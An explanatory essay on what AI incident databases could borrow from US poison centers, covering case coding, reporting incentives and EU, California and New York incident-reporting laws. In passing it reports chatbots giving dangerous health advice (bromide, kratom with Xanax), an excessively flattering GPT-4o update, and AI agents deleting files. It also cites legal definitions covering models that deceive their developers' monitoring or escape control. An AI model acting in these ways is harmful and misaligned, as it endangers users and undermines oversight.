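# What AI Incident Surveillance Could Learn from Poison Control and Toxicovigilance

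## Poison centers and AI incident databases: what each records

A poison center is a telephone service that advises people who have swallowed, inhaled or touched something that may harm them, and the doctors who treat them. Its staff record every case, and the records pooled across a country are also used for toxicovigilance, the continuous collection and expert assessment of poisoning cases to find and reduce toxic hazards. For example, forty similar calls about sick children from different states may point to a dangerous product.

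AI incident databases are newer than poison centers but have a related aim. They collect accounts of harm linked to AI, from car crashes to fraud with cloned voices, so that developers, regulators and researchers can learn from them. Their editors work mostly from published reports and do not interview the people involved. Whether these databases could usefully borrow from poison centers depends first on what each kind of record contains.

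### The US poison center network

All US poison centers send their cases to the National Poison Data System (NPDS), a database owned by their national association, America's Poison Centers. According to America's Poison Centers (2026), the centers handled 2,418,426 cases in 2024, of which 2,092,689 were human exposures. An exposure case records one person's actual or suspected contact with a substance, whether or not the contact caused harm. The remaining cases were 285,736 requests for information, 34,919 animal exposures and 5,082 "confirmed nonexposures", in which no contact had taken place. Of the human exposures, 83% were nontoxic or minimally toxic or had at most a minor effect, while 1.8% ended in a major effect or death.

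The statistics page gives 55 centers for 2024, while the association's release of May 2026 gives 53. The release probably uses the current membership, since the association's other 2026 announcements also give 53 accredited centers, and centers sometimes close. The *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers* (Mowry, Spyker and colleagues, 2015) reports that one center closed in September 2013 and another in the same state took over its calls.

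The 2024 figures are the newest complete set. A year's report usually comes out the following December, which gives the centers time to track patients' outcomes, according to America's Poison Centers' *Annual Reports* page. By mid-November 2026 the association had not announced a report on 2025 data, and researchers can obtain summaries of the 2025 deaths only from January 2027, according to its *NPDS Non-Member Data Request Form*. This delay applies only to the finished annual tables. In July 2026, the association's *News & Alerts* page already listed 3,190 exposure cases for the first six months of the year involving kratom, a plant product with stimulant and opioid-like effects, compared with 3,803 in all of 2025.

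National collection began in 1983, when 16 centers serving 43 million people pooled 251,012 human exposures. The system was first called the National Data Collection System and later the Toxic Exposure Surveillance System. By 2003 the centers served the entire US population. From 2000 the association worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to make the data usable for surveillance, and NPDS replaced the older system on 12 April 2006. The *2006 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers* (2007) states that 60 of the 61 centers then uploaded their cases automatically, with a median interval of 11 minutes. The median is now 4.88 minutes. America's Poison Centers' *Poison Exposure Data Dashboards* count more than 83 million case records, with over 6,600 added each day.

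A country can have poison centers without a national database of their calls. Iran's drug and poison information centers answer callers using much the same kinds of reference works as US centers, but *A tale of two systems*, a comparison of the two countries, found no Iranian equivalent of NPDS. Building one would have taken a lot of money and labor, and nobody had funded it.

### From a telephone call to a closed case

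A typical call to the national poison control number comes from a parent who has found a two-year-old next to an open bottle of floor cleaner. Unintentional poisonings are most frequent at ages one and two, and household cleaning products are the substances most often involved for children under six.

A poison specialist, usually a nurse or pharmacist with extra training in toxicology, answers the calls. The centers have to provide that training themselves. Mowry and colleagues reported that in 2013 no nursing or pharmacy school taught a curriculum for the job, and that a specialist had to log 2,000 calls within 12 months before taking the certification examination. The Kansas center, for example, had ten certified specialists in 2016 and a medical toxicologist on call around the clock, according to the *2016 Annual Report of the University of Kansas Health System Poison Control Center*.

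At this point the parent has given a lay account, the version of events that someone without specialist training gives before an expert questions that person. The specialist asks for the child's age, sex and weight, what the product was, how the contact happened, what symptoms the child has and what the parent has already done. The specialist enters the answers into the center's case software during the conversation, following coding rules that all US centers share. For the cleaner, the specialist selects an entry from a list of more than 483,000 products. Each product belongs to a generic code, the NPDS code for a class of substances, so analysts can later count cases involving different brands together.

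The center then gives its advice. In two-thirds of the 2024 exposures, the person stayed where they were and needed no medical treatment, and the same would probably be true of this child. Within minutes, the center's software sends NPDS a copy of the record without the family's identity, and automated rules there scan incoming cases for unusual patterns.

The record is still incomplete at that stage. If the case calls for it, the specialist makes a follow-up call a few hours later to learn the medical outcome, the NPDS grade for what happened to the patient. The center closes the case once the patient needs no further advice or no further information is available. Mowry and colleagues report that cases usually close after a few hours, though a complicated hospital case or a death can stay open for weeks or months. They froze the 2013 data for their report on 27 October 2014, almost ten months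 after the year ended, and 570 calls were still open.

Anyone who publishes NPDS data must include a disclaimer from America's Poison Centers saying that callers report the information themselves, that an exposure is not necessarily a poisoning, and that the association cannot completely verify every report.

### From a news article to an AI incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public database run by a nonprofit organization, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its rules are in a handbook by two of its leading figures, Atherton and McGregor (2026), *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, whose current version dates from 1 October 2026. Four terms carry most of the weight:

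- An **incident** is an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part.
- A **report** is a source document about an incident, such as a news article, a court filing or a journal paper. One incident can have many reports.
- An **issue** is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected, for instance a vulnerability that researchers have demonstrated but no attacker has used.
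- A **variant** is a separate incident that involves the same system as a known one, with substantially similar causes and harms.

An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury, as when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually does not qualify.

One incident that involved a poison center also shows how a record comes about. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., August 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had decided to eliminate chloride from his diet. After consulting OpenAI's ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide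 poisoning and psychosis. Newspapers and science websites reported the case.

Anyone may submit such an article to AIID. The submitter enters its web address, title, authors, publication date and full text, and marks it as describing an incident or an issue. An editor then searches the existing records for the event, because a second article about the same event is added as another report, not as a new incident. For a new event, the editor applies five tests: there must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that adequately supports the other four. The causal test is a but-for test of whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system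 to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved. Before publishing, the editor checks the text against the source.

The AI Incident Database recorded this case as *Incident 1166*, with five reports attached: the journal article and four news stories. According to the incident's title, ChatGPT "reportedly" suggested the bromide. The incident is dated 5 August 2025, when the journal published the article. An editor's note explains that the man went into hospital in 2024, on a day the article does not specify. The date follows Atherton and McGregor's rules, which allow a publication date only as a last resort, but a reader who sorted incidents by date would place this one at least seven months too late.

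The hospital's doctors consulted poison control while working out the diagnosis, so NPDS presumably holds a 2024 record of the same man, filed under bromide. Faster reporting alone would not have added ChatGPT to that record, because the man told his doctors about the chatbot only after treatment had relieved his psychosis. Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to his chat log. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but no specific health warning. Their test makes the man's story plausible but does not establish what he read.

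### The size and sources of the AI databases

AIID held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). By mid-November 2026 its incident numbering had reached 1828, which slightly overstates the total if editors have merged duplicates and retired their numbers. US poison centers receive that many cases in about seven hours.

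Newly added incidents are not necessarily recent. The editors added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, but much of their work went into finding older ones they had missed, especially in Balkan and southeastern European news sources (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

The largest collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which contained about 18,935 incidents and hazards around 10 November 2026. Software gathers news articles from a commercial feed, groups those that cover the same event, and sorts and summarizes them. The summaries can be blunter than an AIID editor would permit. For example, the OECD's entry *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026) states in its AI-generated summary that conversations with the chatbot "directly triggered" delusions, hospital stays and family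 breakdowns among several users. The OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's contents as its official view.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, like AIID, takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that AIAAIC had 905 entries in May 2024, when AIID had 657. AIAAIC has a wider scope than AIID. One entry concerns Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator, a controversy about business practice that may not count as an incident, depending on the definition.

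The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds no new cases. It uses large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to classify AIID's reports under five taxonomies. Adding up the four collections would therefore count many events more than once. Because nobody reviews the tracker's classifications by hand, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers.

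### A conversation and a published allegation

The two kinds of record differ mainly in how the information arrives. A poison specialist speaks to the parent, the patient or the treating doctor, and can ask another question when the story does not make sense. An AIID editor reads what somebody has chosen to publish. Atherton and McGregor write that the database records public allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim".

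The sources used by poison centers and AIID overlap somewhat. Poison centers sometimes learn of a death only from a medical examiner or the news media, and NPDS records those deaths separately as indirect reports. AIID editors prefer a court filing, recall notice or official investigation to a newspaper story when they can get one, and such documents may draw on far more questioning than a telephone call allows. But the editors' procedure includes nothing like the poison specialist's follow-up call to find out how the patient is doing.

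NPDS also counts contact with a substance even when little or no harm follows, while AIID requires alleged harm or near harm. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer and no one relies on it, the AIID guide classifies the matter as an issue or a product error. NPDS can therefore show what share of the reported exposures to a product had bad outcomes, whereas AIID has almost no harmless cases to compare with the harmful ones.

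An exposure case concerns one person, but an AI incident can harm any number of people, or none. AIID counts one incident for an alleged romance fraud in Taiwan with more than 20,000 victims (Incident 1824) and one for an autonomous bus that struck a stone wall in Japan and injured nobody (Incident 1825).

A practice borrowed from poison centers would have to help AI incident databases detect emerging harms earlier, measure more accurately how badly people were hurt, or both. These benefits serve recognized purposes of health surveillance, which in the National Academies' *Forging a Poison Prevention and Control System* (2004) include identifying emerging problems and setting priorities among them. A practice can provide one benefit without the other. Faster uploading might reveal a case within minutes but leave its severity unknown, while a follow-up call three weeks later might establish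 the severity of a harm that everyone had already noticed.

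## How reports come in and why people make them

### Advice in exchange for information

A parent calls a poison center to find out whether a child is in danger. The call is free and confidential, someone answers at any hour, and the parent gets advice during the call. To give that advice, the specialist asks about the child and the product, and the record produced as a by-product contains much the same facts that surveillance needs. The parent has good reason to answer accurately, since a wrong answer could lead to wrong advice.

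The help often continues after the first call. The National Academies describe specialists who suggest care at home, reassure the caller and call back until the episode ends satisfactorily. If the patient has to go to hospital, the center alerts the staff there and passes on what it knows about the poison. Specialists call back for the patient's sake, but the center also learns how the case turned out.

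This exchange brings in cases that nobody would otherwise report. A parent whose child licked some floor cleaner and stayed well has no reason to contact a newspaper or a regulator, but still calls a poison center. People also ask about pollutants, bad food, and symptoms they only suspect come from a poison. According to the National Academies, they call partly because they "are not sure who else to call", and the centers refer some of them elsewhere, such as to the local health department.

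Doctors and nurses call for help with treatment. A poison center can suggest which laboratory tests to order, say whether an antidote exists and who stocks it, and advise on dialysis or on moving the patient to a better-equipped hospital. Health care facilities made about 20% of exposure calls in the early 2000s and accounted for 24% of cases in 2024. America's Poison Centers takes the increase as a sign that poisonings are becoming more complex and severe, but the share would also rise if fewer parents called. The Minnesota Regional Poison Center's *Annual Report 2024* counts 10,899 exposure calls from health care facilities, 24,246 from homes, 984 from workplaces and 82 from schools. A single database therefore covers both mild cases, most of which come from homes, and serious ones, many of which come from hospitals.

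The advice also helps to justify the centers' cost. The Maryland Poison Center says poison centers save the country more than $1.8 billion a year in medical costs and lost productivity, largely because callers who can safely stay at home do not go to hospital. That is a poison center's own figure, but it shows how the centers can argue for funding without mentioning surveillance.

Poison centers offer callers confidentiality, which matters most to people who have taken illegal drugs and limits what can be done with the data afterwards. Researchers who want NPDS data must apply for it. They use America's Poison Centers' *NPDS Member Data Request Form 2025* (2025) to name their collaborators and describe the request, and reviewers then decide whether to approve it. AIID can be far more open because it works from published material, and Agarwal and Nene found that anyone could download a weekly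 copy of the database. An AI service that took confidential calls would need controls closer to those of NPDS. Such controls can also make follow-up harder. In 2004 the National Academies reported that hospitals' reading of US health privacy rules was making it harder for poison centers to learn how patients had fared.

### Online tools and the move to chatbots

People who would rather type than talk can use webPOISONCONTROL, an online tool from the National Capital Poison Center in Washington, D.C. The user enters the substance, the amount and the person's age and weight, and the tool recommends staying at home, calling a poison center or going to an emergency department. It handles simple cases, such as a healthy person without symptoms who has swallowed one product by accident, and refers more complicated ones to a specialist. America's Poison Centers directs people to its own site, PoisonHelp.org,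 for online support, and the New Jersey center also answers questions by online chat.

An automated tool can collect the same fields from every user at any hour, at little cost per case, but it can ask only the questions that somebody wrote in advance. Bruce Ruck, managing director of the New Jersey center, says in a Rutgers Health article that the most important information sometimes emerges only in conversation.

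Poison centers now warn that people are asking general-purpose chatbots instead. In Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns*, the medical director Craig Smollin argues that AI assistants "can't safely evaluate an exposure", because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. He adds that chatbots often give good advice at first but drift into unsafe answers as users rephrase their questions. Drummond's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* describes a man in Japan who started vomiting within 30 minutes of eating wild mushrooms that an AI had called edible. It also describes a 19-year-old in California who died after combining kratom with the sedative Xanax. ChatGPT had reportedly assured him that the mixture would ease his nausea. According to Drummond, some people choose AI because it seems anonymous, although many chatbot companies store the conversations.

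Chatbots can also lead people to call poison control. Rutgers Health describes a 32-year-old pregnant woman who took her husband's antidepressant by mistake and asked an AI platform what to do. It told her to call the Poison Help line and offered no diagnosis. Within minutes she was speaking to a specialist in New Jersey.

These are individual cases publicized by organizations that want people to call, and they don't show how many callers the centers have lost. Human exposure cases even rose slightly between 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were already popular.

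Poison centers received 1,110,635 requests for information in 2002. By 2024 the number had fallen by 74%, while exposure cases had fallen by only 12%. Half of the 2002 requests were from people trying to identify a drug. A web search can now often do that, so many of these callers probably switched to search engines before chatbots existed. If people started asking chatbots about exposures instead of calling, poison centers would no longer have records of those cases. Details of the product, dose and patient would remain in an AI company's chat logs, uncoded and mixed with everything else people type, and nobody would call back to check on the patient.

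### How AI harms come to light

AI incident databases offer much less to the person reporting. Agarwal and Nene submitted a test incident to both AIID and AIAAIC, and found that reporting was voluntary and neither database offered an incentive for it. In May 2024, seven submitter names, including "Anonymous" and AIAAIC, accounted for just over 70% of AIID's incidents. Daniel Atherton alone had submitted 149. The Guardian was the most common source of the underlying reports, with 143, followed by The Verge and The New York Times. Anyone could use the form, but in practice AIID depended on a few regular contributors who followed the English-language press.

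Journalists can find victims who would never fill in a form and publish facts a company would rather keep quiet. But they choose events that are new, severe or connected with a famous name. If someone follows a chatbot's advice on a medicine and feels sick for a day, newspapers probably won't report it, but a poison center would record it if the person called.

Many people with a complaint about an AI product probably take it to the company, through a support request, an abuse form or a thumbs-down button. The company can look up the conversation and may be able to suspend an account or correct the system. Its complaint files are perhaps AI's closest equivalent to a poison center's case records, but each company keeps its own and outsiders usually cannot see them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them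 when they release a new frontier model, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill does not require them to count the messages or pass them on.

Employees are another source of reports. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the protection against retaliation does not extend to outside organizations that evaluate the models.

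### What companies must report by law

A legal duty can produce a report even when the company would gain nothing by making one. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued for collecting reports of adverse events because even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every serious harm. Regulators could then deal with some of the reported problems under their existing powers. SB 53 refers to the California report in its findings, but its reporting duty covers only a small set of extreme events. The table gives the position in December 2026.

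| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Authorities must protect confidential information and trade secrets | Formally applies, but probably has no practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
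| EU AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As above | Applies |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority for the 24-hour notice | Exempt from public records requests | In force since 1 January 2026 |
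| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable public authority for the 24-hour notice | Exempt from public records requests | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the provider of a high-risk AI system must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the organization using the system becomes aware of the incident. AI CERTs, a certification company, summarizes the shorter deadlines for deaths and for damage to critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), an announcement of draft guidance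 on the reporting duty, lists early detection of risks among its aims.

The legal category "high-risk" covers AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define the category until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for the products. It did not postpone the incident-reporting duty in Article 73, which has applied since August 2026. But that duty is limited to high-risk systems, so it can hardly operate before the rules for identifying them apply. The law firm Pinsent Masons also counted incident reporting among the delayed obligations when legislators reached their provisional agreement.

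The delay will have a lasting effect because systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will remain outside the Act unless their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers must comply by August 2030. National authorities were not ready anyway. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated theirs by June 2026.

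The Omnibus also changed who will receive some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group will report to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the national authority.

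The EU reporting duty that already works in practice covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) records that the Commission issued a standard form for these reports on 4 November 2025.

California's "critical safety incident" can take any of four forms:

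- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training has set), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.
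- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The case of the man who poisoned himself with bromide would fit none of these. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider, since it includes serious harm to one person's health even when the AI caused it indirectly. A company might therefore have to report a similar case in Europe under the duty for general-purpose models. But it would first have to hear about the case, and this man told his doctors rather than OpenAI.

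New York adopted much the same definitions but set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that alerts the police to an imminent danger must still report to the state's new AI office within 72 hours, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

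Both states also provide for reports from the public. California already accepts them through a confidential portal, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Under the law, a report should include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Few members of the public could provide the last two. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, and the law doesn't promise members of the public any advice in return.

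Outsiders will learn little from either state's system. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's legislators and governor can receive the incident reports, perhaps with alleged trade secrets removed. The public will get only an annual summary of anonymized, combined information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Poison centers protect the patient's identity but still put the details of each case into a shared database. The two states keep the details of each incident confidential, so an outside researcher could not check whether two companies had reported the same kind of failure.

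### A service that helps the person reporting

None of these routes gives a harmed person immediate help, which a service modeled on poison centers could offer. A man who has sent money to a fraudster using a cloned voice needs help stopping the payment and securing his accounts. A student who finds a fake sexual image of herself needs it taken down before it spreads. A family whose relative is becoming delusional during long conversations with a chatbot needs a referral to crisis care. A small business whose AI agent has started deleting files needs help cutting off the agent's access, changing its passwords and saving its logs.

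These services would differ greatly in what they contributed to surveillance. An adviser cannot contain a misbehaving agent without knowing which system it is, what it can access and what it did, all of which belongs in an incident record. A bank can stop a fraudulent payment without anyone finding out which program cloned the voice, and the victim seldom knows. Crisis counselors need to know the patient's state of mind much more than the chatbot's version. For fraud and mental health crises, the service would have to ask extra questions for the record, preferably after the urgent problem was under control.

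Services for victims of intimate image abuse help with a common AI harm without functioning as AI incident surveillance. The UK's Revenge Porn Helpline helps adults get intimate images of themselves removed, and it has reported a success rate above 90%. The charity behind it also runs StopNCII.org, which handles AI-generated images as well as real ones. Its software creates a digital fingerprint of the picture on the victim's own device, and participating platforms use the fingerprint to find and block copies. The picture never leaves the device, which probably makes victims more willing to use the service, but the fingerprint can't be used to identify which AI tool made the image.

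Who runs the system also matters. An AI company can see the logs and act on them immediately, but a record of harm could expose it to lawsuits and bad publicity. A regulator has no product to defend, but a business might hesitate to ask for help from an agency that could later fine it. Many poison centers belong to universities or hospitals. California's is part of the school of pharmacy at the University of California, San Francisco, and answers to the state's emergency medical services authority. But according to the National Academies, some centers provide contract services to industry, so the model does not exclude company money.

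A university or nonprofit could probably run an AI service on similar terms, if companies that contributed money had no say over what it recorded. The service would also need agreements with banks, platforms and AI developers, because without them its advisers could offer little beyond suggesting the company's own support form. AIID's editors would be well suited to receive anonymized records, but the service would need different staff to answer urgent calls.

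An easier start would be for poison center specialists to ask callers whether they had consulted a chatbot and, if so, what it had told them. The New Jersey case came to light because the center learned that the woman had asked an AI first. The question would not identify every such case, but it would take a few seconds and reach people who already have a reason to call.

### Would people call?

One objection is that most AI harms are not emergencies. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program may never learn that AI was involved, and could do little about it right away if they did. People injured by a driverless car call an ambulance. A fake video of a politician may harm the public without giving any one viewer a reason to ask for help.

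The existing databases give this some support. Agarwal and Nene list six AIAAIC entries from 2024 with a worldwide scope. They concern Adobe's training data, OpenAI's use of YouTube videos, pornographic images of celebrities made without their consent, scientific papers with AI-written introductions, invented remarks attributed to Vladimir Putin, and a period when ChatGPT produced gibberish. Only the pornographic images clearly involve people who would want urgent help. Six entries are a small sample, though, and choosing entries with a worldwide scope favors diffuse harms over injuries to particular people. The databases also depend on the press, which may overlook the private troubles that would lead someone to call.

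Most people who call poison centers are not in serious danger. They call because they are worried and think an expert can settle the matter. An AI helpline could attract people for the same reason. For instance, an employee who has pasted confidential records into a chatbot might call to ask whether they can still be deleted. But people have to notice that something has happened, connect it with AI and expect the call to help. People affected by hidden discrimination don't notice it, so finding it takes audits of the systems.

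Slow harms can still reach such a service through professionals. In the bromide case, the hospital's doctors consulted poison control. Psychiatrists, school counselors, bank fraud teams and legal aid lawyers could do the same for AI. They see many people with similar problems, and they might well call to ask whether others had seen the same problem and what had worked. An AI service could start with a line for these professionals, which would need fewer staff than one open to everyone and would bring in cases that someone had already examined.

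## Identifying the product involved

A caller to a poison center may say "Clorox", "bleach" or "the stuff in the white bottle". Callers to an AI helpline would say "ChatGPT", "the bank's chatbot" or just "an AI". Someone has to turn the caller's words into a code before such cases can be counted together, and the code chosen determines which cases an analyst will later find.

### From a brand name to a generic code

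The *NPDS Coding Users' Manual* (2014), from the American Association of Poison Control Centers (now America's Poison Centers), sets out the rules for US centers. The most specific code is a seven-digit product code, which identifies a brand and often its strength or form. Specialists pick it from POISINDEX, a commercial database kept up to date by the company that produces the drug reference service Micromedex. Each product also belongs to broader groups. Clorox Bleach, for example, has the generic code "Bleaches: Hypochlorite", which falls within the minor category of bleaches and the major category of cleaning substances. Every product has exactly one generic code, and most centers' software fills it in when the specialist selects the product.

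The *2022 Annual Report of the National Poison Data System* (Gummin, Mowry and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of nearly 468,000 products under 1,115 generic codes, or about 420 products per code. These codes formed 188 minor and 68 major categories. The product list has since passed 483,000. In 2014, the database had about 380,000 products and about 1,000 generic codes, so the number of products has grown faster than the number of codes.

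Every exposure case must have a generic code, but the product code is optional. The manual tells specialists to choose a branded entry only if they know the brand. IBM Watson Health's *AAPCC Generic Codes* (2019) lists separate codes for superglue, epoxy, and unknown types of adhesive. If a caller can say only that a child swallowed some glue, the specialist can use the code for unknown types. The case still counts as an adhesive exposure, although it cannot help anyone investigating a particular brand.

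The manual is less strict about a medicine's strength. A specialist who knows the brand but not the strength may pick one arbitrarily, so a comparison of 200 mg and 400 mg tablets could include some guesses. The centers' software must also keep the substance name as the specialist typed it, so reviewers can check the coded entry against it.

### When a product is too new to have a code

A new brand of bleach is easy to code. The specialist uses the generic code for bleach, leaves the product code blank and describes the product in the notes. A new kind of substance is harder to code because the closest existing class may contain mostly other substances.

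A joint committee of poison center members and Micromedex staff revises the generic codes. Gummin and colleagues also credit a Rapid Coding Team, which presumably adds codes that cannot wait for the usual revision. Analysts can build alerts on a code once it exists, but adding a code also changes the data.

Fentanyl shows how a new product code can create an apparent trend. The opioid is both a hospital painkiller and an illegally manufactured street drug, and the illegal form had been spreading in the United States since about 2013. The NPDS code for non-prescription fentanyl became active only on October 30, 2019. Gummin and colleagues report a significant shift from prescription to non-prescription fentanyl in the 2019 data. At least part of that shift probably came from the new code, which let specialists record a distinction the old codes had missed. A chart of the non-prescription code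 alone would seem to show an epidemic starting in autumn 2019.

To study the longer trend, Gummin and colleagues searched for both codes and the earlier codes mapped to them. They found 53,144 fentanyl exposures between January 2000 and June 2023. Monthly counts of cases with more serious outcomes closely followed national fentanyl deaths (R² = 0.917), though any two series that rise for years will tend to correlate. Combining the codes corrects the total but cannot show how many of the earlier cases involved illegal fentanyl. That information could come only from the centers' case notes, where those recorded it.

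A new code can also distort the figures for its first year. NPDS introduced a code for minor cannabinoids, the less common compounds of the cannabis plant, during 2022, so its first annual count covered only part of the year. Comparing that count with the one for 2023 would exaggerate any increase. The 2022 report includes a warning beside the new code and says that some categories need a customized search until they have existed for more than a calendar year.

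No coding system can correct a false label by itself. Glidden, Gladden and colleagues studied 143 suspected exposures to counterfeit prescription pills containing fentanyl, mostly in patients aged 15 to 34. Most of the patients were admitted to hospital, and 69% of those needed intensive care. A patient may sincerely report taking a familiar painkiller, and a specialist who coded that answer would record the painkiller instead of fentanyl.

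### The European Union's formula code

Annex VIII of the EU regulation on classifying and labeling chemicals requires a Unique Formula Identifier (UFI) on the package of mixtures that present a health or physical hazard, including many cleaners, paints and glues. The UFI is a 16-character code that software generates from the company's VAT number and a formulation number. A caller can read it out, and the poison center can look up the composition filed under it. Products with different brand names can share a code if their composition is the same. A company that changes a product's composition beyond set limits needs a new code, even if it keeps the brand name.

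The company must file the ingredients and their concentrations, either exactly or within permitted ranges. It also supplies the product's names, hazards, toxicological information, packaging, color and intended use. Each country where the company sells the product appoints a body to receive the filing. These bodies must keep the information confidential, so shoppers and competitors see only the code. The bodies may use the information to answer medical questions and, if their government asks, to compile statistics on where safety measures need improvement.

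When the European Commission adopted the system in 2017, it said poison centers had reported trouble identifying the product in up to 40% of calls, which could lead to unnecessary treatment. That figure predates the code, so it doesn't measure how well the code has worked. The burden on companies was clear early on. Paint shops, for example, mix colors to order, and each shade would have needed its own filing. The EU postponed the first deadline by a year, to January 2021, and then changed the rules so that shops could rely on the codes of the paints they mixed.

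### How AIID names an AI system

AIID's editors already follow rules much like those for product and generic codes. Atherton and McGregor tell them to enter a specific system where they can and pair it with a reusable class. For example, they pair ChatGPT with "large language models" and "chatbots", and Waymo Driver with "automated driving systems". If a source doesn't identify the system, they enter only the class. They must not infer that OpenAI or Google made a tool just because its output looks familiar or because most people use that company's products.

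A poison center product has a single generic code, but one AI system can belong to several AIID classes. Adding the incidents for chatbots to those for large language models would therefore count many incidents twice.

AIID also lists the developer and the deployer separately. This distinction has no real equivalent for a bottle of bleach, whose contents are the same whichever shop sells it. But if a bank builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model, the bank may write the chatbot's instructions and decide which accounts it can reach. Two banks using the same model could have very different accidents, so an investigator needs to know both the developer and the deployer.

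Changes to these fields can distort trends, as the fentanyl code did. Under the current guide, editors should name the implicated system and its class in new incidents whenever the evidence supports it, but they need not research a missing system when revising an old incident for another reason. A rise in incidents tagged with a given system may therefore partly reflect better tagging. Editors also merge duplicate entries, which can suddenly change a company's total without any new incident. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they took their data.

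Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found no field for an AI system's version in AIID or AIAAIC and included one among the 30 fields they proposed. AIID also displays classifications contributed by outside groups. According to AIID's *List of taxonomies*, one of these covers the known AI technology behind an incident, but that describes the kind of system, which can stay the same through many versions.

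The gap affects AIID's own rules, because an editor must decide that two events involved the same system before recording one as a variant of the earlier incident. The guide warns researchers that a product can change substantially under one brand name, and that a system named in 2022 may differ technically from the one with the same name in 2026. It doesn't specify how much a system can change before editors should count it as a different one.

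### Why a chatbot's name is not enough

The name "ChatGPT" doesn't identify a particular model, because the service has run on a succession of models since 2022. Even a model's name may not identify the version involved. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model excessively flattering. People who used GPT-4o before the update, while it was live and after its withdrawal could all correctly give the same model name.

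A company can also change a chatbot's behavior without altering the model. It can rewrite the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation, give the model a tool such as web search, or adjust the filters that block certain answers. The chatbot's behavior can differ between users too, because of their saved preferences and its memory of their earlier conversations.

A minimum identifier for AI incident records could have five parts:

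- the name of the product and how the person reached it, such as through an app or another company's website
- the date and time of use, with the time zone
- the model version, if the screen or a log shows it
- a configuration code, issued by the company that runs the system, for one combination of model, instructions, tools and safeguards
- how the reporter knows the version: from a log, a screenshot, memory or inference

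The last item has a precedent in NPDS, where poison specialists record whether the quantity of a substance is exact, an estimate or the maximum possible. This lets later readers tell a measured amount from a guess.

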